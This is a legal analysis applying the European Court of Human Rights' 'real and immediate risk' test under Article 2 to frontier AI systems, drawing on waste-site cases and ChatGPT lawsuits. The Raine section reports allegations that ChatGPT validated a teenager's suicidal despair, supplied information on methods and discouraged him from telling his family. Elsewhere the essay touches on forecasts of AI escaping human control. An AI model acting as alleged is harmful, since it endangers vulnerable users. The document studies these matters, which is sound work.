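# When a specific frontier AI system could present a real and immediate risk to life

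## The legal test and the questions it puts to an AI system

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights provides that "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law", and it forbids the state to kill intentionally, with narrow exceptions. The Convention binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union whose members include the United Kingdom and Turkey. It does not bind the United States or China, where most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have their headquarters. A claim under Article 2 can be brought only against a state, not against a company, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is the final authority on what the Article means.

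The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) describes a duty on states to safeguard the lives of people within their jurisdiction, in addition to the duty not to take life unlawfully. The guide is a digest of case law that the Court's registry prepares, and it does not bind the judges. To safeguard life, a state must at all times have a regulatory framework, meaning general rules and the means to enforce them. It must also take operational measures, which are concrete steps against a particular danger, such as a warning, an inspection or a suspension, but only when it knows, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to life.

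The operational branch raises the harder question for a frontier AI system. Such a system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, together with the software and safeguards around it. Safeguards are measures, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limited access, that stop a system from using or giving out a dangerous capability. Private companies build nearly all frontier systems, but private ownership does not take them outside the state's duty. Guidance on AI in the Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter* applies the duty to threats from private individuals and entities, and cites the leading judgment on operational measures in support. That judgment concerned how much the police in east London should have inferred from one man's conduct.

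### Osman v United Kingdom

In 1986 the headmaster of Homerton House School in London noticed that a teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, had become attached to a pupil, Ahmet Osman. According to the European Court of Human Rights, Paget-Lewis photographed Ahmet, gave him money, followed one of his friends home, and in April 1987 changed his own name to Paul Ahmet Yildirim Osman. Someone sprayed graffiti about the two boys around the school, and someone stole their files from the school office. Over the following months the Osman family reported a brick through a window, burst tyres, a smashed windscreen and glue in the front-door lock. In December Paget-Lewis's car hit a van carrying the friend. On 7 March 1988 he shot and killed Ahmet's father, Ali Osman, and wounded Ahmet.

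The Osman family argued that the police had missed a series of clear warnings. The European Court of Human Rights decided their claim in *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), using a rule now called the Osman test. Claimants must show that the authorities knew, or ought to have known, that an identified person's life was at real and immediate risk from someone else's crimes. They must also show that the authorities failed to do something within their legal powers that could reasonably have been expected to avert the risk. The court reasoned that policing is difficult, people are unpredictable and resources are limited, so the duty must not become an impossible or disproportionate burden, and not every claimed risk can trigger it. It also rejected the British government's proposal for a higher threshold of gross negligence or wilful disregard.

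The family lost after the Court examined each warning in turn. A psychiatrist had examined Paget-Lewis three times and had not found him mentally ill. None of the vandalism threatened life, and no evidence connected him with it. He had allegedly told education officials that he might "do a sort of Hungerford", a reference to a mass shooting in an English town four months earlier. The Court thought that, even if he had said this, he more likely had in mind a deputy headmaster whom he blamed for the loss of his post. The family had proposed steps such as searching his home or detaining him under mental health law. The police reasonably believed that they lacked the grounds for an arrest or a search, and the Court could not say that any of the proposed steps would have stopped him.

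The police therefore had no duty to act, despite having plenty of disturbing information, because nothing in it indicated that this man threatened the lives of this family. This is a difficult precedent for anyone trying to build a case about an AI system from many separate signs of danger.

### The four elements

The authorities are judged on what they knew or should have known at the time. The European Court of Human Rights repeated the warning against hindsight in *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), the case of a father who shot his son at school three days after the mother had reported him to the police. But it also treated the assessment of risk as part of the duty. In domestic violence cases the police must make their own inquiries and ask the relevant questions, rather than expect the victim to volunteer every detail, so a state can breach its duty by failing to ask. It is uncertain whether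 this applies outside domestic violence, because the Court relied on two decades of research into how such violence escalates, and no comparable body of research exists for AI systems.

A risk is real if it is substantial or significant and not remote or fanciful, according to JUSTICE's *Rabone & Anor v Pennine Care NHS Foundation* (2012), a case note by a legal organisation that intervened in the proceedings. The case concerned Melanie Rabone, a 24-year-old psychiatric patient who took her own life in 2005 while on two days' home leave from hospital. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rabone and another v Pennine Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2012), the judges found the risk real because experts had testified that any ordinarily competent psychiatrist would have thought she needed protection.

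*An immediate risk.* The same judges read "immediate" as "present and continuing". The UK Human Rights Blog's *Rabone and the rights to life of voluntary mental health patients* (2012) reports that Lord Dyson found this phrase, from an earlier judge, helpful and refused to replace "immediate" with "imminent". The risk to Rabone was immediate because it existed when she left the ward and continued until she died. In *Kurt* the European Court of Human Rights said that the word has no precise definition and that its application depends on context. It pointed to *Opuz v. Turkey*, where the authorities knew of six violent episodes and of a husband who prowled around with knives and guns, and *Talpis v. Italy*, where the police had intervened against the same drunken man twice in one night. The Court held the authorities responsible in such cases even though they could not have predicted the hour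 or place of the attack. In *Kurt* it kept the word "immediate", although one campaign network had asked it to accept a merely "present" risk, and the mother lost. Some of its judgments use "real and imminent" for the same threshold, including a 2024 ruling on climate change that defines the phrase.

The state must take *reasonable measures*, but it does not breach Article 2 if it sees the danger and responds sensibly, and someone dies anyway. Its response must also respect other people's rights, including those of the person it suspects. A lack of legal powers is only a partial excuse, because the Court in *Kurt* also examined whether the law gave the authorities adequate measures to choose from.

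The British cases set a demanding test. The New Law Journal's *In re Officer L* (2007) reports a ruling by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, that the threshold is high and does not vary with the type of act feared. In the House of Lords' *Chief Constable of The Hertfordshire Police V Van Colle* (2008), one of the judges called the Osman test "clearly a stringent one". A fixed threshold matters for AI because, on the British reading, adding possible victims does not make a remote risk more likely or a distant one more immediate. The argument that a small chance of millions of deaths deserves the same response as a large chance of one may therefore be good policy, but it does little for an Article 2 claim.

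### Unnamed victims and dangers that are not human

The original Osman test concerns a risk to an identified victim from a criminal. Later judgments relaxed both conditions, and otherwise few AI cases would come close to meeting the test.

The European Court of Human Rights' guide lists cases in which the state had to protect society at large. They include murders by convicts on prison leave, a killing by a convicted murderer on licence, a killing by an off-duty police officer, and a mass hostage-taking by terrorists. Nobody could have identified the victims in advance, but in most of these cases the source of the danger was someone already in the state's custody, supervision or employment. A Finnish case about a school shooting went somewhat further. The police had let a student keep his gun even though his internet postings, which contained no specific threat, cast doubt on his fitness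 to have one. The Court stressed that firearms carry a high inherent risk, so states must apply their safeguards rigorously. These cases suggest that being unable to identify a victim in advance is less of an obstacle to a claim than being unable to identify the source of the danger.

The danger also does not have to come from a person. The registry's examples include a minefield, unexploded shells on a firing range, a tree that fell on a visitor at a health resort, earthquakes, and industrial plants. The duty also covers people who are a danger to themselves, as Rabone was. For industrial activity, the Court puts most weight on the regulatory branch. It expects rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision that fit the level of potential risk to life, and it particularly emphasises the public's right to information. A state that runs or authorises a dangerous activity must reduce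 the risk to a reasonable minimum, but Article 2 does not guarantee absolute security in any activity.

A court would not have to decide whether an AI system has intentions, or whether it "acts". If a person uses the system to kill, the case resembles *Osman*, with the system as the weapon. If the system itself causes the death through a fault or unexpected behaviour, the case is closer to one involving a dangerous industrial plant.

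### Diffuse and specific risk

Two terms help to sort warnings about AI, though neither is the Court's own. A diffuse risk is a danger to people in general, with no identified source, time or group of victims. The forecast that some future AI system will escape human control and kill a large part of humanity describes a diffuse risk. A specific risk has a named source, a known way of causing death and an exposed group that can be described. Suppose three hospitals use the same AI system to set insulin doses, and inspectors discover a fault that makes it overdose patients with weak kidneys. The inspectors can name the system and explain how it would kill, and the hospitals could list the patients. A specific risk need not be real and immediate. The fault might occur so rarely that the danger is remote, or the hospitals might already have switched the system off.

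A general forecast of catastrophe fails the *Osman* test as judges usually read it, though not necessarily because its probability is low. If "real" means only "not remote or fanciful", a forecast that many qualified people take seriously might satisfy that element. The comparison with *Rabone* is still awkward, because the evidence in that case was that every competent psychiatrist would have seen the danger, whereas AI researchers disagree sharply about the danger from AI.

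Immediacy is the larger obstacle. A present and continuing risk needs something that exists now and could kill people now, whereas a forecast about unbuilt systems describes a risk that may arise later. Without a specific source of risk, the authorities also have nothing to inspect, warn about or suspend, so a claimant cannot easily name a reasonable measure they should have taken. If such a forecast were enough, every state would owe operational measures against every serious but disputed prediction, about asteroids and nuclear war as well as AI. The Court framed the test to avoid that burden.

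*Opuz* and *Talpis* show that a risk can be immediate even if nobody knows the date of the attack. The Court could be flexible about time because each case concerned a particular man whose record of violence supported the forecast about him. One could argue that the danger from AI is also present and growing, because companies are developing more capable systems today. That argument would be much stronger for a particular AI system with its own record of incidents or test results, and a warning based on that record would no longer be a general one.

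A forecast that fails the Osman test cannot by itself oblige a state to halt a given system. The state still has regulatory duties under Article 2, which apply whether or not anyone is in immediate danger.

### Six questions for each case

No court appears to have applied the Osman test to a frontier AI system, though a ruling by a lower national court could easily have been missed. The registry's guide, updated in February 2025, reports no duty to protect life in a setting that involves an AI system, and the Council of Europe expects the Court to apply the Convention to AI "in the future". Assessing an AI system under the test therefore means extrapolating from cases about teachers, patients, violent husbands and industrial sites. Six questions apply the elements of the test to an AI system.

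1. What could kill? There has to be a route from the system to a death. Developers' tests often yield a capability finding, a result showing that a system can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has used it that way. Such a finding supplies the beginning of a route. Often someone still has to get past the safeguards, obtain materials and carry out the act.

2. How likely is it? This is the question of a real risk. Working safeguards lower the likelihood and a known way around them raises it. Agreement among independent experts would count for a great deal, as it did in *Rabone*.

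3. How soon? A system that the public uses today can pose a present and continuing risk. An unreleased one can do so only through internal use, meaning the developer's own training, testing and use of it inside the company.

4. Who is exposed? The answer may be one user whose messages show that he is in danger, the patients of a hospital, or everyone. The wider the group, the more a claim depends on a clearly identified source.

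5. What did the state know, and when? A developer's knowledge is not the state's. In *Osman* the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the school had passed on its concerns about Paget-Lewis's attachment to the boy over five meetings with the police, although the government said that the officers did not remember important parts of what the school claimed to have told them. By the same reasoning, a developer's report to a regulator could put a state on notice from the day it arrives. A finding that stays in the company's files leaves only the argument that the state ought to have asked.

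6. What could the state have done? The measure must lie within its legal powers and have some reasonable prospect of reducing the risk. The Osman family could list several things that the police had not done, but could not show that any of them would have worked.

The European Court of Human Rights recognises an operational duty only if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk. A claim therefore fails if the answer on any one of likelihood, timing or knowledge is weak. A vague answer about who is exposed is less damaging, at least where the state can identify the source of the risk.

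## Two court cases in which a known hazard became a real and immediate risk

The Osman family lost because nothing the police knew pointed clearly enough to a threat to their lives. Claimants in two later cases, both about waste, had much better evidence on that point, and they won. In Istanbul, the authorities left a rubbish tip as it was after experts warned that it could explode. Around Naples, Italy failed for decades to deal with the illegal dumping of toxic waste. The Italian judgment also shows how the European Court of Human Rights handles scientific doubt, which matters for AI because much about its dangers is disputed.

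### A warning about methane in Istanbul

*Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2004, concerned a household rubbish tip in Ümraniye, a district of Istanbul. Four districts used the site from 1972 under the authority of Istanbul City Council. It covered about 35 hectares on a slope above a valley. The nearest built-up area was at first 3.5 kilometres away, but over the years people built homes without permission until a slum stood next to the tip. Maşallah Öneryıldız built his house there in 1988 and lived in it with twelve relatives.

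In April 1991 Ümraniye District Council, which was preparing to sue the city council for damages, asked a local court for an expert inspection of the rubbish tip. The experts were a professor of environmental engineering, a land registry official and a forensic doctor. They reported on 7 May 1991 that the tip broke the national regulations on solid waste and that no wall or fence separated it from homes fifty metres away. They also explained that the tip could kill people, because rotting waste gives off methane, which can explode when it mixes with air in a certain proportion, and the tip had no system for collecting or burning the gas. They wrote that the damage "could be very substantial given the neighbouring dwellings".

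The city council and the councils of the three other districts that used the tip had the report by 27 May. In June three of these councils asked the court to set it aside, complaining that the experts had worked without their knowledge, but they filed no further argument. The Prime Minister's Environment Office urged the local authorities to correct the defects. In August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye asked a court to close the tip temporarily. The city council opposed him, pointing to its plans for modern replacement sites. It had already awarded a design contract for those sites, but nobody installed a system to vent gas from the existing tip.

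The methane exploded on 28 April 1993, nearly two years after the experts had reported. The refuse slid onto about ten homes and killed 39 people, nine of them relatives of Öneryıldız. A month later the district council told the press, "We knew it and were expecting it."

Before the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, the Turkish government objected that the judges who first heard the case had never tested whether the danger was real or immediate. The European Court of Human Rights answered in a single paragraph that the risk of an explosion had arisen long before the experts described it, and could only have grown while the site went on operating in the same condition. The Court therefore regarded neither the reality nor the immediacy of the risk as being in dispute. Two judges disagreed with the majority about Article 2, but in *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Türmen and Maruste*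 they too accepted that the mayors of Ümraniye and Istanbul knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk.

The Court relied on the condition of the site, where the gas, the lack of vents and the nearby homes were constant. It did not estimate how probable an explosion was or when one might happen. The tip had been in use for almost twenty years when the experts inspected it, so the chance of an explosion on any particular day may have been small. The Court's approach is close to the British reading of "immediate" as "present and continuing".

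The Court based its finding about the authorities' knowledge on information they had before the accident. Hindsight may still have influenced the judges, since 39 people were already dead and later experts had confirmed the 1991 report. The Court found that the departments in charge of the tip must have known about the danger from methane, because specific regulations dealt with it. Other authorities knew by 27 May 1991 at the latest, when they received the report. The Court added that the state's duty to protect the residents was stronger because the state had set up the site and authorised its operation.

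The government also presented the choice as one between doing very little and removing thousands of people from their homes. The Court considered a smaller step, a gas-extraction system. The authorities had the power to install one, the regulations already called for it, and it would not have taken an excessive share of public money. The authorities should also have warned the residents, but the Court held that a warning would not have been enough without practical measures to reduce the risk.

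The state also could not shift responsibility to the people who had built there illegally. After the accident, experts working for the public prosecutor had assigned a quarter of the liability to the residents, but the Court answered that the state had repeatedly granted amnesties for illegal building, and that the authorities had charged the residents council tax and supplied them with public services.

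The second violation concerned the response to the deaths. Where a dangerous activity has killed people, Article 2 also requires an independent official investigation that can lead to criminal penalties if the findings justify them. A criminal court gave the two mayors suspended fines of about 9.70 euros each for negligence in their duties, but did not address responsibility for the deaths.

### Toxic waste around Naples

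The European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) concerned a much larger and more scattered danger than the explosion at a single tip in Istanbul. Criminal groups, businesses and private individuals had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste across parts of the Campania region, some of it hazardous. Local people and officials call the area Terra dei Fuochi, or "Land of Fires". Government directives list ninety affected municipalities, with a population of about 2.9 million.

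The state had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s. In 1996 a parliamentary commission noted a local health report of cancer death rates doubling in 35 municipalities. In 1997 a former member of one of the criminal organisations told a second commission about the burial of hazardous waste, and the authorities kept his evidence secret until 2013. Between 2000 and 2002 the regional environment agency found about 980 illegal tips in the provinces of Naples and Caserta. Two studies in 2004 reported raised cancer mortality in parts of the region. In 2011 the US Navy advised its personnel in the area to take precautions. Italy passed its first general law on the problem in December 2013.

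The Court applied the definition of a "real and imminent" risk from *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, its 2024 Grand Chamber judgment on climate change. A "real" risk is a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life". An "imminent" risk is physically close to the person and close in time. The Court also warned that a general rule may be impossible because so much depends on the circumstances.

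Physical proximity was easy to show in Campania, because the claimants who succeeded lived in the listed municipalities. Imminence was harder to show, because carcinogens can take many years to cause a disease and nobody could say that any particular resident would soon fall ill. The Court accepted that the risk was imminent because these people had lived for a considerable period amid pollution that was "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable" and had not ended when they brought their claims. It therefore based imminence on current exposure, even though any deaths might come much later.

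Italy's main defence was that no one had scientifically proved that the pollution had caused the illness of any claimant or deceased relative. The early studies had not established a definite link either, but the European Court of Human Rights thought that they raised credible concerns about life-threatening effects and that further research had been urgent. Once satisfied that the claimants faced a sufficiently serious risk, the Court did not require them to prove that a particular pollutant had caused a particular illness.

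As in *Kurt*, the state's duty included investigating the risk, although this case did not involve domestic violence. If uncertainty about the effects could cancel the duty, a state could fail to investigate and then use its ignorance as a defence. The Court described its approach as precautionary, but it did not hold that a speculative risk is enough. The general risk had been known for a long time, and the Court confined its remarks to "the specific circumstances of the present case".

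The judges then found delays in almost every part of Italy's response. Officials had no systematic approach to identifying polluted land before 2013. They then concentrated on farmland, and eight years later they had still not assessed some of the plots they had identified. In 2014 the government had ninety days to adopt a regulation, but it did not do so until 2019. By then workers had finished cleaning only about 3% of the sites listed for decontamination across the region, a list that included sites unconnected to the illegal dumping. The Court gave Italy some credit for improving cancer screening, health monitoring and policing, and it accepted that states have wide latitude in choosing their methods. It still held unanimously that Italy had violated Article 2, because it had not shown the diligence that such a serious threat demanded.

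Usually the Court leaves a state to decide how to put a violation right. Here it used a pilot judgment, a procedure for problems that affect many people and would otherwise produce a stream of similar cases. At the time, 36 similar applications from about 4,700 people were pending. It ordered Italy to adopt general measures in line with three recommendations:

- a comprehensive strategy, with timetables and resources, for finding and assessing polluted areas, managing the risks, studying the effects on health and stopping the dumping;
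- an independent body to monitor progress, including members with no institutional ties to the state, which would publish its findings;
- a single public platform with regularly updated information about the pollution and the response to it.

The deadline is 30 April 2027, two years after the judgment became final. The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's intergovernmental body, supervises compliance. The Court postponed its decision on compensation and indicated that the amount might depend on how Italy responds.

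The Court recommended a plan, a supervisor and better information, partly because the danger had so many sources that no single action would have ended it. None of these is the kind of emergency order that a campaigner against a particular AI system might want, but a case about one identifiable system could produce a narrower order.

### The argument from precaution

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, use the right to life to argue for duties concerning AI systems that do not yet exist. They claim that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, though they do not claim that extinction is likely. They start from the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law and holds that, where serious or irreversible harm is possible,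 a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective measures.

They acknowledge that the Osman test refers to a real and immediate risk, but think a duty limited to such risks would be of little use against grave dangers of unknown probability. They cite the UN Human Rights Committee, which has interpreted the right to life in a separate treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as covering "reasonably foreseeable threats". In a case against Australia, the Committee considered the effects of sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has also endorsed precaution against serious environmental damage. They also rely on the Strasbourg cases about dangerous activities, including *Öneryıldız*, and on the Strasbourg Court's principle that rights must be practical and effective. They reason that a protection that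 begins only at the last moment is neither.

*Öneryıldız* supports their argument less than they suggest. They group it with cases in which the duty arose from a merely potential threat, but the tip had killed 39 people by the time the Court heard the case, and the Court expressly found that there had been a real and immediate risk before the explosion. *Cannavacciuolo* would help them more, although they do not cite it in their discussion of the right to life. In that case the Court relied on precaution under Article 2 and refused to treat scientific uncertainty as an excuse.

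In Campania, however, people were known to be exposed to waste in the soil and smoke in the air, and the uncertainty was about the effects. Researchers could sample the land and follow the cancer rates. A comparable AI case might involve a companion chatbot that hundreds of thousands of teenagers use every day, with early studies linking heavy use to suicide without proving that the chatbot causes it. The exposure would already be known, and the state could investigate its effects. *Cannavacciuolo* would then be a good answer to a government that demanded proof of causation before doing anything.

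An uncertain event can create a real and immediate risk, as it did in Ümraniye, where the explosion might never have happened. But there the source of the danger was already in place, experts could explain the chemistry, the people it threatened lived fifty metres away, and only the ignition was missing. A forecast of extinction from unbuilt AI is uncertain in a different way, because nobody knows whether the dangerous system will ever exist.

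Druzin and colleagues could reply that this is why precaution is needed. If a future system escaped human control, the mistake might be impossible to correct, so a state that waited for the hazard to exist would have waited too long. This is a strong argument for legislation, but it has a problem as an account of Article 2, because the Court requires a threat to be "sufficiently ascertainable". If precaution could replace that requirement, it would no longer exclude anything. In *Cannavacciuolo* the Court used precaution in a more limited way. Once satisfied that a serious risk existed, it held that doubts about individual effects did not remove the duty.

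The argument is stronger if it concerns general rules. Druzin and colleagues mostly want states to regulate AI development, including by licensing and supervising it, and they do not claim that Article 2 requires a state to shut down a named model. *Öneryıldız* supports part of this. Turkey had argued that a broad reading of Article 2 would let people complain merely because they lived near an airport, a nuclear power station or a munitions factory. The European Court of Human Rights replied that the duty to safeguard life applies to any activity, public or private, in which life may be at stake. The Court would consider how contingent the risk was when deciding whether the state had breached that duty.

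In *Cannavacciuolo*, though, the Court said that Article 2 applies to an inherently dangerous activity only if there is a "real and imminent" risk. The two passages do not fit together neatly. Perhaps the best reading is that a state must regulate dangerous activities at all times, but an individual can complain about poor regulation only if it has led to a death or exposed someone to a real and immediate risk. On that reading, a government could owe a duty to regulate frontier AI before anyone could enforce it in Strasbourg. A court would also have to accept that developing these systems is inherently dangerous, like running a waste site or testing nuclear weapons, and the Court has not yet faced that question.

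Druzin and colleagues discuss stronger and weaker versions of precaution. The strongest requires a developer to prove that a product is safe before selling it, but they concede that this does not yet have enough international support. The weakest permits a state to restrict a product without waiting for proof of harm, but does not require it to. This version could help a government defend its suspension of an AI system against a trade complaint, but it would not help a claimant whose government had chosen to do nothing.

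Critics of precaution say that it ignores the downsides of regulation. The article quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that AI will certainly bring substantial benefits, while there is no consensus that it threatens human existence. In response, the article cites Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who nevertheless accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and no one can assign it a probability. This dispute is about how much risk a society should accept, and a court applying Article 2 would give the government wide latitude on that question. Even a reader persuaded by Sunstein would therefore still need the facts of a particular case to show a real and immediate risk.

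### What an AI case would need

The first requirement is a source that someone can locate. There can be more than one, since the European Court of Human Rights acknowledged that the pollution in Campania came from many sources, often on private land. The danger was legally manageable because the state had identified the affected municipalities. For AI, the equivalent would be a particular model, or a family of products with the same fault, and some knowledge of where they are in use. Pointing to "advanced AI" in general would not be enough. If thousands of people had copied a model's files, the case would resemble Campania more than Ümraniye, and a court might expect a coordinated programme rather than one technical fix.

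A competent source would also have to have warned of the risk. In Istanbul the warning came from experts who had inspected the site, and in Campania from parliamentary commissions, prosecutors and medical researchers. Three councils tried to have the Istanbul report set aside, but the Court gave this little weight because the councils never pursued the challenge. A safety evaluator who has tested a particular AI system and can explain how it could cause a death would be in a similar position to the Istanbul experts. A researcher who estimates the probability of human extinction would not be, however prominent, because he would not have inspected anything the authorities could fix.

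The date of the warning matters too. The Turkish authorities had almost two years to install vents, and Italy had two decades. An AI company may find a dangerous capability only weeks before it releases the system, or after people have begun to use it. The Court expects authorities to act in good time, but neither judgment settles how much warning a government must have had to be at fault. If the state had already written a rule that required the missing safeguard, a claimant could use the first part of the reasoning in *Öneryıldız* to argue that the responsible officials ought to have known of the danger even without a report.

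Finally, it has to be possible to describe the people in danger. There can be many of them, since the Court accepted a risk to residents of an area with 2.9 million inhabitants, but they need a connection to the hazard. Both judgments could define that connection by where people lived. Proximity is difficult to apply to software, which can reach someone on another continent as easily as someone next door. A court could probably treat using a product, or depending on a hospital or power station that the system controls, as equivalent to living beside the tip. A risk to everyone with an internet connection would be much harder to fit into the definition, unless the evidence showed how the system could reach and kill them.

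## Deaths linked to ChatGPT: when the person at risk can be identified

*Osman* concerned a danger to one family, whereas the rubbish tip in Istanbul threatened everyone who lived beside it. The AI cases that most resemble *Osman* concern deaths linked to ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI runs on its frontier models. Bereaved relatives and survivors have sued OpenAI, mostly in California. They are suing a company, not a government, and the Convention binds neither the United States nor Canada, where the two best-documented cases happened. The facts still show how the Article 2 test would work if similar deaths occurred in a member state.

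### Raine v OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed their original *Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August. The account below is theirs, and no court has yet tested it at trial.

According to the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by late autumn was confiding in it about anxiety and suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT's replies validated his despair, gave him information about methods, and discouraged him from letting his family see what he was planning. They say he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts and by April was having more than 300 chats a day.

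Adam's parents also blame changes in OpenAI's rules. In 2022, ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI allegedly instructed it to continue such conversations without encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". The parents say that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Orlins, a New York public defender, reports these counts from the complaint in the newsletter post *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*.

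OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* describes the company's reply of November 2025. OpenAI argued that Adam had broken its terms of service, which forbid users to seek advice about suicide. It said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. It also accused the parents of quoting selectively from the chat logs. The full logs remain under seal, so outsiders cannot check either account. According to Orlins, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

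In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the number had reached 33 by 1 December. The two sides still disagreed about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. This question is central because OpenAI argues that product liability law does not cover services.

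Much of the California litigation is about whether ChatGPT made Adam worse. Under Article 2, the first issue would be whether his life was at risk, whatever the cause. Melanie Rabone's hospital had not caused her illness, but it still had a duty to protect her. OpenAI's evidence that Adam had a long history of suicidal thoughts may help its defence in California, but in an Article 2 case it would help to show that the risk to his life was real.

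If the parents' account is accurate, most of the six questions have fairly clear answers. The route to death was short, and the person exposed was one boy, whom OpenAI could probably have identified from his paid subscription. The alleged earlier attempts suggest the risk was present and continuing in the weeks before he died. The software's flags are weaker evidence, because a score of 90% presumably measures the program's confidence that a message concerned self-harm, not the writer's chance of dying.

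An Article 2 claim would fail the knowledge requirement because the parents do not claim that any public authority knew about the conversations. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew either. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents claim that the company could have stopped the conversations or sent Adam's messages to human reviewers, but chose not to. If so, a program had scored the messages, and possibly no employee had read them.

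The sixth question, about what the state could have done, would have been easy to answer. Officials who knew what Adam was writing could have called his parents, sent someone to see him or arranged urgent psychiatric care, all without any power over OpenAI.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 nine people, including the attacker, died in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. According to the authorities, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that around two dozen people were injured.

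OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in 2025. It told a local radio station that its staff had considered a referral to the police but decided that her activity did not indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) also reports that the company was cautious because an unannounced police visit can distress the account holder and referrals raise privacy concerns. Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second account. According to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, OpenAI said it found this account only after the police had published her name.

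These facts come from OpenAI, but what its staff had concluded is disputed. Families of seven victims sued in April, and people who were at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. The plaintiffs allege that in June 2025 the company's investigators found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations and public policy team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations or politics played any part. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing that British Columbia was a better place to hear them.

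This case closely resembles *Osman*, as both involve a human attacker, a series of warnings and a dispute about how seriously to take them. ChatGPT's role is less clear. *Family of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim files civil claim against OpenAI* (CityNews, 2026) reports one family's claim that it helped Van Rootselaar plan the attack. For the Article 2 test, however, her conversations with ChatGPT matter mainly as evidence of what she might do.

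How likely an attack was in June 2025 depends on what she had written, which the public has not seen. If the investigators did find a credible threat against real people, it would be strong evidence of a real risk. Immediacy is harder to show because the attack came eight months later. In *Opuz* and *Talpis* the European Court of Human Rights accepted uncertainty about the date, but the authorities in those cases knew of repeated violence. The second account may be the best evidence of immediacy. If Van Rootselaar went on writing about an attack until February, the risk was probably continuing, but the families would have more difficulty showing this if she had dropped the subject.

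It is also unclear whether the conversations pointed to a particular school or person. As far as the reports show, Van Rootselaar was not in the state's custody, supervision or employment, so the closest comparison is the Finnish school shooting, in which the student had made no specific threat.

If OpenAI had reported Van Rootselaar, the police would have had a reason to visit her, assess her state of mind and find out whether she could get hold of a gun. Under the reasoning in the Finnish case, they might have had to check for guns even if the conversations did not prove a real and immediate risk. But OpenAI says it contacted the police only after the attack. A full Article 2 inquiry would also cover what the police, doctors and teachers knew from other sources. CityNews reports that she had written online about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters, and that the gaming platform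 Roblox had also banned her.

### When a state ought to have known

A company can have a warning about a named person that state authorities don't have. Claimants in a case like Tumbler Ridge would therefore have to show that the authorities should have obtained it.

They could do so most easily if someone else had already warned the police. Suppose a mother in a member state tells the police that her son is discussing an attack on his classmates with a chatbot. If the police never ask the company for the conversations, they cannot easily claim that they did not know about the risk, at least if a court extends the duty to make inquiries in *Kurt* beyond domestic violence. The police would need a quick way to ask the company. OpenAI promised Canadian police a direct point of contact only after the shooting.

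Without any such warning, the argument is much weaker. To learn about every user in danger, officials would have to read private conversations or require companies to search them. That would conflict with the right to private life in Article 8 of the Convention, and with the Court's refusal in *Osman* to impose an impossible burden. Since February 2026 governments have known that AI companies sometimes hold warnings of this kind. Knowing about this gap supports a claim that a state should pass rules on referrals, but it does not identify any particular person. Duties to report AI incidents mostly concern failures of the AI system, so they may not cover a user who confides a plan to kill.

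A rule on referrals would need a threshold, and OpenAI's was close to the Court's. It seems sensible for a company to call the police when the risk is serious enough to oblige them to act. But the police can learn things the company cannot, such as whether the user has a gun or a history of violence. A company that waits until it is sure of an imminent risk is making the state's assessment with less information. A lower threshold would also cause problems, because many people who write about violence are writing fiction or venting anger, and the police could receive more reports than they could check. In its letter to the Canadian government after the shooting, OpenAI promised stronger procedures for contacting the police, but only "when conversations cross the line into an imminent and credible risk".

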